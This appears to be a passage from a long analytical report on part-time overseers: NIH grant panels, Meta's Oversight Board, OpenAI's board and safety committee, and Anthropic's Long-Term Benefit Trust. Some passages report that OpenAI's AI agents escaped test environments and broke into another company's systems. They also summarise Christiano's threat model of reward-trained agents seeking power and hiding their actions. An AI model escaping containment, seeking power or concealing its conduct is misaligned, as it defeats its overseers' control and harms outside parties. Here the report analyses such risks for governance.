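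Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants ranked in the top 20 percent, because NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Among these grants, the percentile explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. In random pairs of one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, the more cited grant had the better percentile 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Grants in the top two percentiles received significantly more citations, but from the third percentile to the twentieth, the ranking was a poor predictor of citations.

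Both papers can be right, partly because they address different questions. Li and Agha asked whether better scores go with better results on average, and a sample of more than 100,000 grants can reveal even a weak trend. Fang and colleagues asked whether the scores could help someone choose between two good applications. In their data, a score ten percentile points better went with about 96 more citations. The standard deviation of citations in the full sample was 574, so citations varied far more among grants with the same score than they did, on average, between a good score and a slightly worse one.

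Panels also seem to be better at separating weak applications from strong ones than at picking out the strongest. The Australian study is consistent with this, since three-fifths of its applications were never funded, however the scores varied. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the best. Part of that gap is due to chance, because two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same ones.

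The top two percentiles fit the pattern less well. Li and Agha also found that scores predicted results most strongly among the very best applications. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels can identify outstanding and weak applications but can't rank those in between. Another explanation it offers is that famous researchers get both the best scores and more citations because they are famous. Citations are also a crude measure of good science, and neither of the large studies can show how well panels reject weak work, because both cover only research that NIH funded.

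Some of the uncertainty would remain even if reviewers had unlimited time, because panels judge plans and research is unpredictable. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible percentile, 17 percent produced no cited work. NIH staff follow the projects after the award, and a panel usually sees a project again only if the researcher applies to renew the grant. Renewals made up 44 percent of the grants in Li and Agha's sample. But nobody tells a panel about the good ideas it turned down, so its members have little chance to learn from those mistakes. A committee that approves a company's safety plan would have the same trouble learning from its mistakes unless someone later told it what the company did.

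### Coping with too many applications

One response to overload is to limit applications per person. NIH (2025) announced in the summer that it would accept no more than six a year from any lead researcher, starting with the September 25 deadline. It also said that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas. It had found that AI tools enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. Before such tools existed, the work of writing proposals kept the numbers down. Reviewing 40 applications takes three reviewers about 600 hours at the British rate, while the applicant may have spent very little time on them.

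The limit stops extreme cases, but NIH expected it to affect relatively few people, and total applications have since reached a record. Thousands of researchers can each submit one more proposal without breaking the rule, and low success rates give them a reason to do so. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post by an NIH reviewer, puts the overall success rate at about 13 percent in fiscal year 2025, down from about 20 percent. It attributes the drop largely to a policy of committing several years' money to a grant at once. At 20 percent, a researcher needs an average of five applications to win a grant, and at 13 percent almost eight. Researchers also resubmit many of the good proposals that fail.

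Other funders reject some applications before the full review. In 2012 NSF introduced short preliminary applications and rejected 75 percent of them. *Assessing health research grant applications* compared eight funding rounds at a health research funder before and after a similar change. After the change, the average round needed 208 outside reviews instead of 423, although it attracted 22 more applications. At five hours per review, that saves more than 1,000 hours per round. The first sift then matters most, but it can receive very little human attention. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the applications to a British cybersecurity funding call before any person saw them.

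Shorter forms and smaller panels also save time. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* describes a trial in which simplified reviews agreed with the usual process on close to 75 percent of decisions and cut review costs by 33 to 78 percent. Cole and colleagues found about the same rate of disagreement when they repeated the full process with new reviewers, so the simplified review may have been about as good as the usual one.

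NIH has also simplified what its reviewers score. They used to give separate scores on five criteria, and their overall scores depended mostly on the methods. Like IRB members who concentrate on the wording of consent forms, they may have favored the part where flaws are easiest to point out. Under a new framework, they give one score for the importance of the research and one for its rigor and feasibility, and check whether the applicant has the necessary expertise and resources. In the first round, covering more than 31,000 scores, importance had almost as much weight as rigor, according to Reed. This is partly because the instructions don't let the overall score be better than the score for importance. Still, the change shows that a funder can redirect reviewers' attention without asking for more of their time.

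In August 2026 NIH proposed a larger change to what panels report. Members would still score each application, but applicants and program staff would see only whether it was "most competitive" (the top 25 percent), "competitive" (the next 25 percent) or not discussed. NIH argued that scores are imprecise and that staff rely on them too much. The American Institute of Biological Sciences opposed the plan in its comments (AIBS, 2026).

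Broad categories fit the evidence that panels can't reliably rank good applications, but they would also hide which applications scored in the top two percentiles, where scores do seem to be informative. They would also give NIH's full-time staff more power. With a success rate of 13 percent, NIH could fund only about half of the "most competitive" group, and staff would choose which half. Li and Agha found that the few grants staff had funded despite very poor scores did better than expected from their scores, which is a little support for trusting staff. But these were only about 1 percent of the grants, and staff had presumably picked them with special care.

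A partial lottery is another way to choose among applications that a panel can't rank. Reviewers remove the weak proposals, and the funder then draws lots among the rest. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH could identify the top 20 percent and choose among them at random or by its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. A draw at least makes the role of luck explicit, and it doesn't favor famous applicants. A funder could still use the information in the highest scores by funding those applications directly and drawing lots only among the remainder.

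How much reviewing time a lottery saves depends on when the draw takes place. If reviewers must first read every proposal to remove the weak ones, a lottery saves time only by shortening discussions. A German funding program held its draw before peer review, so reviewers read only the proposals that were drawn. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* also links this early draw to lower estimated costs. However, an early draw discards excellent and poor proposals at the same rate. Any lottery also gives researchers a reason to submit more applications, so a funder that uses one probably needs to limit them.

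## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook, Instagram and Threads and which to leave up. Its members have other jobs, but a permanent staff prepares their cases and later checks whether Meta did what the board asked. Because the board publishes its rulings, outsiders can see what part-time overseers of a technology company achieve with full-time help.

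### Members, staff and money

Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, expected its Oversight Board to have up to 40 part-time members and 30 to 40 staff. The board chose its first cases in October 2020 and had 21 members five years later. Dawn describes them as academics, media veterans and civil society figures. In *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020), Facebook promised to carry out the board's rulings unless doing so could violate the law, and gave up any power to remove members.

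Reports of the members' hours differ widely. According to Broadband Breakfast, Facebook expected 15 to 20 hours a month, and one of the co-chairs, Michael McConnell, doubted that the work would take that long. Business Insider's *Facebook is reportedly paying its Oversight Board 6-figure salaries* (2021), citing The New Yorker, reported about 15 hours a week. The low figure comes to 180 hours a year, about the same as for an outside director in New Zealand, and the high one to 780. Together, 21 members would work between 3,780 and 16,380 hours a year. A staff of 35 working 1,800 hours each would add 63,000 hours, roughly four to 17 times the members' total.

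Meta funds the Oversight Board through a Delaware trust, a legal form that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust uses for a different purpose. Meta can't revoke the trust, so it can't withdraw money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling. But it keeps a good deal of influence under the trust agreement, as amended up to December 22, 2025 (Oversight Board, 2025). Meta appoints the trustees, who control the money and earn $200,000 a year before adjustment for inflation. They need Meta's consent to amend the agreement.

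Trustees serve an initial two-year term, then three-year terms. Meta can direct a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term and in the opening months of each three-year term. The published text contains the garbled word "sixtwelve", which suggests that an amendment lengthened the opening period from six months to twelve. If so, Meta can now remove a trustee during half of each three-year term instead of a third. Meta has only indirect influence over the Board's members, because the trustees must agree before a member loses a contract or a further term.

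Another recent change gave the board's part-time members more say in how its staff are used. Under the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), the trust's bank either held one of the management seats in the company that runs the board or chose who did. The co-chairs have since joined the company's managers, though only the trustees can direct payments from the trust.

### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

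Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can appeal to the board, and Meta can also refer cases (Oversight Board, 2024). Staff sort the appeals, a committee of members picks the cases, and a panel of members prepares each full ruling. In 2024, the most recent year with annual figures, the board received 558,235 appeals, a third more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). That is one decision for about every 8,600 appeals, though the share of appeals it settled is slightly higher because one decision can cover several posts.

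If the members had divided all the appeals among themselves, they would have had between 24 seconds and just under two minutes for each. Even 35 staff who did nothing else would have had only seven minutes per appeal. The board chooses so few cases that it can study each one closely. Its members work an average of between 58 and 252 hours in total per decision, although some of that time goes to other work. Even the low figure is about twice the time an NIH panel spends reading and discussing one application.

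The 65 decisions were 32 standard rulings, two expedited ones and 31 summary decisions, which are short rulings on cases where Meta reversed itself after the board asked about the post. In nearly half of the decisions, then, a question was enough to get Meta to correct its mistake, much as two IRBs exposed a fictitious study by asking for documents.

Full rulings are slow. The original rules allowed 90 days, and expedited decisions must come within 30. The annual report gives no average, but Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* (December 2025) found that some decisions took most of a year. A post does most of its harm in its first days online, so a ruling months later mainly helps with future posts.

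The board relies on precedent to influence decisions on those future posts. Earlier rulings guide later ones under its charter, and Meta has agreed to consider applying a ruling to identical posts in a similar context where feasible. The board also attaches recommendations about Meta's rules and systems, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may reject. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, told Platformer that single rulings mean little unless the board links them to wider problems.

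Some of the board's recommendations have reached far more people than its appeals process does. In 2021 the board took up a breast cancer awareness post that Meta's software had wrongly removed. Meta then built a better classifier, a program that sorts posts by content, and over 28 days in 2023 the company sent 1,000 additional posts about breast cancer to human reviewers instead of removing them. Another recommendation led Meta to let users avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing a short lesson. Nearly 3 million people started the lesson in three months of 2025, and more than 80 percent finished it.

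The board has its own data team to measure such effects, which few part-time bodies can afford, but the measurements are open to doubt. After Meta relaxed its ban on some uses of the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly, "martyr"), the team found 19.5 percent more posts per day that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. But Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas at about the time the team began its second measurement, and people may have used the word more for that reason.

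How many of the Oversight Board's recommendations Meta has adopted depends on what counts as adoption. In its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (December 2025), the board wrote that Meta had implemented 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta reported that it had committed to implement, or explore implementing, 80 percent of 326. The annual report has a more detailed breakdown from August 2025.

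| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports that it has done this or already did, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

Published evidence thus confirms full or partial adoption for 34 percent. The true share may well be higher, since some changes are not publicly visible, but the 75 percent figure appears to include work that Meta has only begun. Without staff to check its answers, the members would have had to rely on Meta's own count.

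### Cross-check

Under its cross-check program, Meta gave posts by prominent accounts extra review before removing them. The posts stayed up during the review, sometimes for weeks or months, while Meta removed similar posts by ordinary users more quickly.

The board could have learned about the program's scale much earlier. In January 2021, Facebook asked it to rule on the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts and to consider a broader question about political leaders, but didn't mention cross-check. The company described the program only after the board asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through ordinary moderation. It later said that cross-check applied to a "small number of decisions". That September, The Wall Street Journal used documents from a whistleblower, Frances Haugen, to report that the program had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The company then admitted to the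 board that it shouldn't have described the number of decisions as small.

The members had asked a good question, so inattention wasn't the main problem. They got a misleading answer and couldn't inspect the program themselves. An employee with access to the documents had to raise the alarm.

After the leak, Meta asked the board for a policy advisory opinion, a broad review of a company policy. The board published it in December 2022, more than a year later, with 32 recommendations. The opinion revealed publicly for the first time how the program worked, and Meta conceded that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement. Meta also reported that it cut the time taken to resolve cases by 96 percent between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. That figure covers 90 percent of the cases, so it may leave out the slowest ones.

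In October 2026 the board found a different fault in the same program. Meta had wrongly removed accounts of No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). The Oversight Board (2026) said it was unclear why cross-check, which exists to prevent such mistakes, hadn't included these accounts. Nearly four years after its opinion, the board evidently still couldn't see for itself which accounts the program protected.

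### The changes of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which lets users write and rate corrections. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech about immigration and gender. These changes affected far more posts than all the board's rulings combined, but Platformer reported that the announcement "blindsided" the board. In its first response, the board welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking.

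The board criticized the changes in April, when it ruled on cases that the new rules affected. It found that Meta had acted "hastily", Dawn reported, but the rules had already been in force for more than three months. In two prominent cases about posts hostile to transgender people, a divided board upheld Meta's decisions to leave the posts up.

Working more hours before the announcement wouldn't have helped board members, because Meta had no duty to consult the board and didn't tell it what was coming. Afterward, staff could have prepared a critical response within days, so members' limited hours don't explain the board's delay. Carozza told Platformer that comparing the board to a court had constrained it by discouraging comment outside its cases. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the board since its creation, blamed its dependence on Meta's money, which she thinks makes members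 less willing to push back.

Meta did consult the board on how to extend Community Notes to other countries, but it had already made the larger decision to adopt the policy. According to Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the board agreed to advise on the extension. In September 2026 Meta announced a test in 16 Latin American countries. FinanzNachrichten (2026), a German financial news site, reported that the board saw benefits for free expression but warned of the risks.

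### What more staff would change

The board's record supports the view that a permanent staff makes part-time members more effective. Staff reduce half a million appeals to a list that members can consider, and they track hundreds of recommendations for years after the members have moved on to other cases. No IRB discussed earlier followed its decisions so closely. But nobody has compared similar boards with and without staff, and some of the benefit may come from publishing the rulings or from the members' prominence.

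Critics make a strong case that this help reaches only as far as the board's mandate. Platformer lists revelations from 2025 that the board did not comment on, including a forecast of $16 billion in revenue from scams and ads for banned goods, and internal rules that let Meta's chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. Meta disputes much of this reporting. Because the board rules on posts, it has no regular way to examine chatbots or advertising revenue, however many people it employs. The board acknowledged in its five-year report that it depends on Meta to answer its questions and never gets as much access as it would like.

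Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and social media platforms under EU law, takes on many more cases than Meta's Oversight Board, but its decisions aren't binding. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, the platforms couldn't or wouldn't hand over the content, so the centre couldn't judge independently whether the suspension was right, a problem that more reviewers wouldn't solve.

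The board's mandate has grown, though slowly and with Meta's agreement. The board began reviewing decisions to disable accounts, and in June 2026 it said that one ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). It has also published a study of whether AI language models stifle political speech. Its statement about No Kings concerned no pending case, and it criticized Meta for restricting the ad accounts of Brazil's president during an election. The board could evidently have spoken about more than it did in 2025, so its silence then was partly a choice.

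The board was still issuing rulings in September 2026, and it has money through 2027. Meta added $30 million to the trust in 2024, when the board also cut its budget, but the agreement doesn't oblige Meta to pay for the board's operations after the money runs out. If Meta stopped paying, the board would find it harder to keep its staff than its members. The members have other jobs and could go on meeting and publishing opinions for a while, but they would have nobody to sort the appeals or check what Meta did with their recommendations.

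## OpenAI's safety committee and the board before it

Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts that are already online. OpenAI's part-time overseers face the earlier decision of whether and when to release a new AI model. They also have more legal power than the Oversight Board, and in 2023 they used it to dismiss the chief executive.

### The board of 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its board kept control when OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. By November 2023 the board had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI full time. The other three had jobs elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was director of strategy at a Georgetown University research center. Some earlier directors were probably even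 busier. Shivon Zilis, who served from 2020 to 2023, testified that she had worked 80 to 100 hours a week at three of Elon Musk's companies, though perhaps not in the same years, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*.

A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive, and no shareholders could replace the directors. But the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. Altman said in court that it had no money for grants until recently because its wealth consisted of shares it couldn't easily sell (Daily Journal). That explains why it had no staff to make grants, but the outside directors also had no full-time staff to check what managers told them.

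### What the directors didn't know

Much of the evidence about the old board comes from a lawsuit by Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who also has a competing AI company. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. The former directors testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers used their testimony to support his case against a competitor.

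Zilis complained that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the board first, California Insider reported. Toner had already said in a 2024 podcast that the directors learned of the launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the events of November 2023, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Managers might therefore not have expected the launch to matter. But ChatGPT became OpenAI's best-known product within weeks, which shows the weakness of letting managers decide what is important enough to report.

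Other testimony concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a group that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release. Toner learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the group's approval. In November 2023 OpenAI released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without the group's review, and Altman told the directors that it didn't need one. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the review. If a full-time executive was misinformed, part-time directors would have had trouble getting accurate information. Toner said she "was used to the board not being informed about things."

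The directors could not have learned what management's papers left out by spending more hours reading them. Requiring notice before every release and taking reports directly from the Deployment Safety Board might have helped, and neither would have taken much of their time.

The directors were better informed about a proposal to buy a large amount of energy from Helion, a company trying to generate power by nuclear fusion. Altman and Brockman disclosed their financial interest in Helion and did not vote. Zilis still thought the deal was a major bet on speculative technology. The directors' difficulty was judging whether fusion would work, which time and expert advice could have made easier.

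The warning that led to Altman's dismissal came from Sutskever, who was both a director and a senior manager. Fortune (2026) reported that he confirmed in court that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying". In an earlier deposition, he said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited even though he had a vote and more information than the outside directors. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about trusting what the chief executive said. She also said that the nonprofit structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed.

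### The dismissal and its reversal

On November 17, 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman. Toner's reasons included his lack of honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Sutskever also signed, and later said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned as chief executive the following Tuesday, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

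The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, because employees and Microsoft could take away most of what the directors controlled. After the announcement, the directors could not have changed that by working more hours.

More time before the dismissal might have helped the old board. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a short timeline, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct didn't require removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

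WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. At one minute per document, the reading alone would take 500 hours. Three people with other jobs and no staff could hardly have done this work in secret within a few weeks. They could have hired a law firm, but a long inquiry would have been hard to hide from a chief executive who sat on the same board.

WilmerHale's conclusion about product safety and Toner's testimony that Altman had not given the board complete information about safety risks can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A director may have no evidence that a particular product is dangerous and still conclude that nobody on the board could find out from this chief executive whether it was. Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence, because OpenAI published only the summary.

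In court, Altman described his dismissal as "an incredible betrayal", California Insider reported. One of the experts on nonprofit governance called by OpenAI testified that most of the nonprofits he had examined had less control over their for-profit subsidiaries than OpenAI's did (Piedmont Exedra). The jury sided with Altman, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury considered claims of breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so its verdict doesn't settle whether Altman kept the directors properly informed.

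### The committee's members

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. In September it made the committee independent of management, and Altman left. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members and described their job. Company leaders brief them on safety evaluations before major releases, and they can delay a release until their concerns are addressed. They also receive regular reports on current models and have contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams.

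The committee still had four members in November 2025, and a fifth joined in September 2026. In the table, we assume that none of the original members has left since.

| Member | Other work | Seat on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department | No, observer only |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general, founding director of a national security institute at Vanderbilt University | Yes |
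| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and company director, formerly general counsel of Sony | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Senior technical adviser at a US government center that tests AI models | No, observer only |

All five are part-time overseers. When Seligman joined OpenAI's board in March 2024, she sat on the boards of three public companies, which would make her a busy director by Fich and Shivdasani's definition. D'Angelo has a commercial interest in OpenAI's models because his company is a customer. Kolter's field is closer to the committee's work, and he co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests the security of AI systems.

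Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the directors who joined after the 2023 crisis lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Christiano's appointment partly answers this criticism. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He also helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback and is a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If expertise helps overseers get more done in each hour, as research on company directors suggests, Christiano should need less time than most people to spot a weak safety test.

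Christiano is keeping his job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, says he will take no part there in matters related to OpenAI or in any model evaluations. This keeps someone with a duty to the nonprofit from judging OpenAI or its competitors for the government. It also means the center can't use one of its leading experts for model evaluations, a central part of its work.

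In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives two reasons for thinking the danger is urgent. First, within several months to several years, AI systems may be able to do AI research without people. Each improvement could then produce more and better AI researchers, and progress could become extremely fast. Second, developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. Christiano thinks that if developers build a far more capable system before solving this second problem, they will permanently lose control of it. His subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control is 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three.

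He doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it acts well, and he says that joining doesn't mean he endorses its safety practices. He also wants outsiders to judge AI developers by verifiable behavior. Outsiders can't yet judge the committee that way, because it keeps its proceedings confidential.

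### What the attorneys general require

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who protect charitable assets, agreed, on certain conditions, not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out similar terms.

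The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits humanity, not the interests of shareholders. The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if a model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The chair must also receive the information the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety.

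OpenAI also had a year to name a second nonprofit director with no seat on the company's board. By early September 2026 Kolter was still the only such director out of ten, but Christiano's appointment seems to meet the condition. The overlap between the boards matters because most of the nonprofit's directors also have to look after the company's financial interests when a decision doesn't concern safety. One advantage of the overlap is that directors who serve on both boards hear more about the company.

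Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the terms largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The main change is that OpenAI must now give California advance notice of any material change to those powers. Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

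Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has not released the contract that gives the committee its right of approval or the board resolution that defines its authority. OpenAI also has not explained which decisions it counts as matters of "safety and security". A narrow definition could keep many decisions away from the committee without reducing its formal powers.

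### Delayed releases

In November 2025, Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Six months later, when he had to answer under oath, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information or more data had delayed a release on many other occasions. He said managers had not resisted.

This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers propose. Its requests for data also resemble the questions that two IRBs used to expose a fictitious medical device.

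We can't tell from the testimony how often the committee delays a release, because the number of releases it reviewed isn't public. If it reviewed 20, two formal delays would be a rate of 10%, four times the rate at which the Israeli boards refused something. If it reviewed 80, the two rates would be the same. OpenAI also hasn't said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays that they didn't much mind. A harder test would be an order to hold back an important model for months while competitors released theirs. The committee has the legal power to order this, but its members know that employees and investors forced the previous board to back down within days, and the new terms don't remove that kind of pressure.

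### Who informs the committee

The committee's information comes mainly from the people it oversees. The chair has a broad right to information, but it covers only what managers give the company's directors. If a problem never reaches those directors, nobody has to report it to the chair. Boeing's board missed early warnings about the 737 MAX because they never reached it.

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from its test environments and broken into another company's systems. Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know whether the safety committee had heard about earlier failures of those environments. If managers hadn't told the committee, it lacked information it needed. If they had, it's unclear how closely members read the reports and whether they used their power.

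Changes among the safety staff can also affect what the committee learns. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) said the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in different groups now handle different risks. Much of the dispute is therefore over whether to call this arrangement a team.

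A committee that depends on briefings also depends on whoever combines the findings. Specialists may judge each risk better than a single team would, but somebody must still notice when two moderate risks add up to a serious one. That job now falls largely to the head of safety. Committee members could rely less on that one person's summary by hearing from each specialist separately, which would take a few more hours per release.

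### The dismissed researchers' letter

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The three replied in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to raise concerns.

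They deny leaking to the press or acting outside their jobs. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, during an investigation for which OpenAI was still writing the rules. Balesni had worked with other companies on a joint commitment to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says board members and top executives knew about this. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

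The public evidence doesn't settle who is right about the dismissals. If OpenAI's account is correct, employees who follow the rules should have little to fear, although they may still be unsure what the rules allow. If the researchers are correct, people who worked closely with outside experts lost their jobs for conduct that had been normal a month earlier. Either way, staff who become afraid to speak will report fewer concerns, and a committee that hears mainly from company leaders would lose one of its few independent sources.

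The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. It also asks for clear rules on working with outside organizations, and for a halt to developments that make models harder to monitor. The committee could look into the first two requests without much technical work. It could also ask a random sample of safety staff, in confidence, whether they still feel able to disagree. Twenty half-hour conversations would take ten hours. Hospital ethicists who visit wards do something similar. Random selection would keep managers from choosing whom the committee hears.

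### Time and staff

The time members spend on the committee's work is the least documented thing about it. OpenAI's 2024 announcement doesn't give the members' hours or the number of meetings, and the terms with California and Delaware set no minimum for either. The members may work more or less than the 242 hours a year that directors of American public companies average. Kolter's testimony about repeated requests for data suggests that someone reads the material closely, but it doesn't show whether all the members do.

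The committee also seems to lack its own staff. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people for grants and general operations. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Nathan Calvin, one of the report's signatories, had told O'Brien in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

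This is hard to blame on a lack of power, because OpenAI's terms with California require the company to give the nonprofit, without charge, the staff and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could ask for several full-time analysts who answer only to the committee. It may have done so privately, since the agreement that governs these resources isn't public.

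Such analysts could catch lapses like the one involving OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which contains its rules for deciding how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but in early September 2026 the published version still dated from April 2025. It didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also contained no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level, although OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level and had already rated its Astra model critical for its hacking ability.

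OpenAI announced in August that it would update the framework, and the committee may have discussed the gaps in private long before. But an analyst could have found the gaps and raised them in April using only the published framework and a calendar, and an overseer needed no new powers to ask about them.

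## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the company's directors, and the directors oversee the managers who build and release the Claude models. This power is less direct than that of OpenAI's safety committee, which can delay a release itself. Trustees and outside directors both have other jobs, so a trustee who worries about a new model has to act through a second group of part-time overseers.

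### How the trust controls the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's for-profit arm, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, uses Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth in 2022, the directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation.

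Directors who are allowed to protect the public may still have little reason to do so. Normally only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, as Anthropic pointed out when it announced the trust in 2023. The company therefore created a special share for the trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The number of directors the trust could elect grew in stages and was to reach a majority of the board within four years.

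Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
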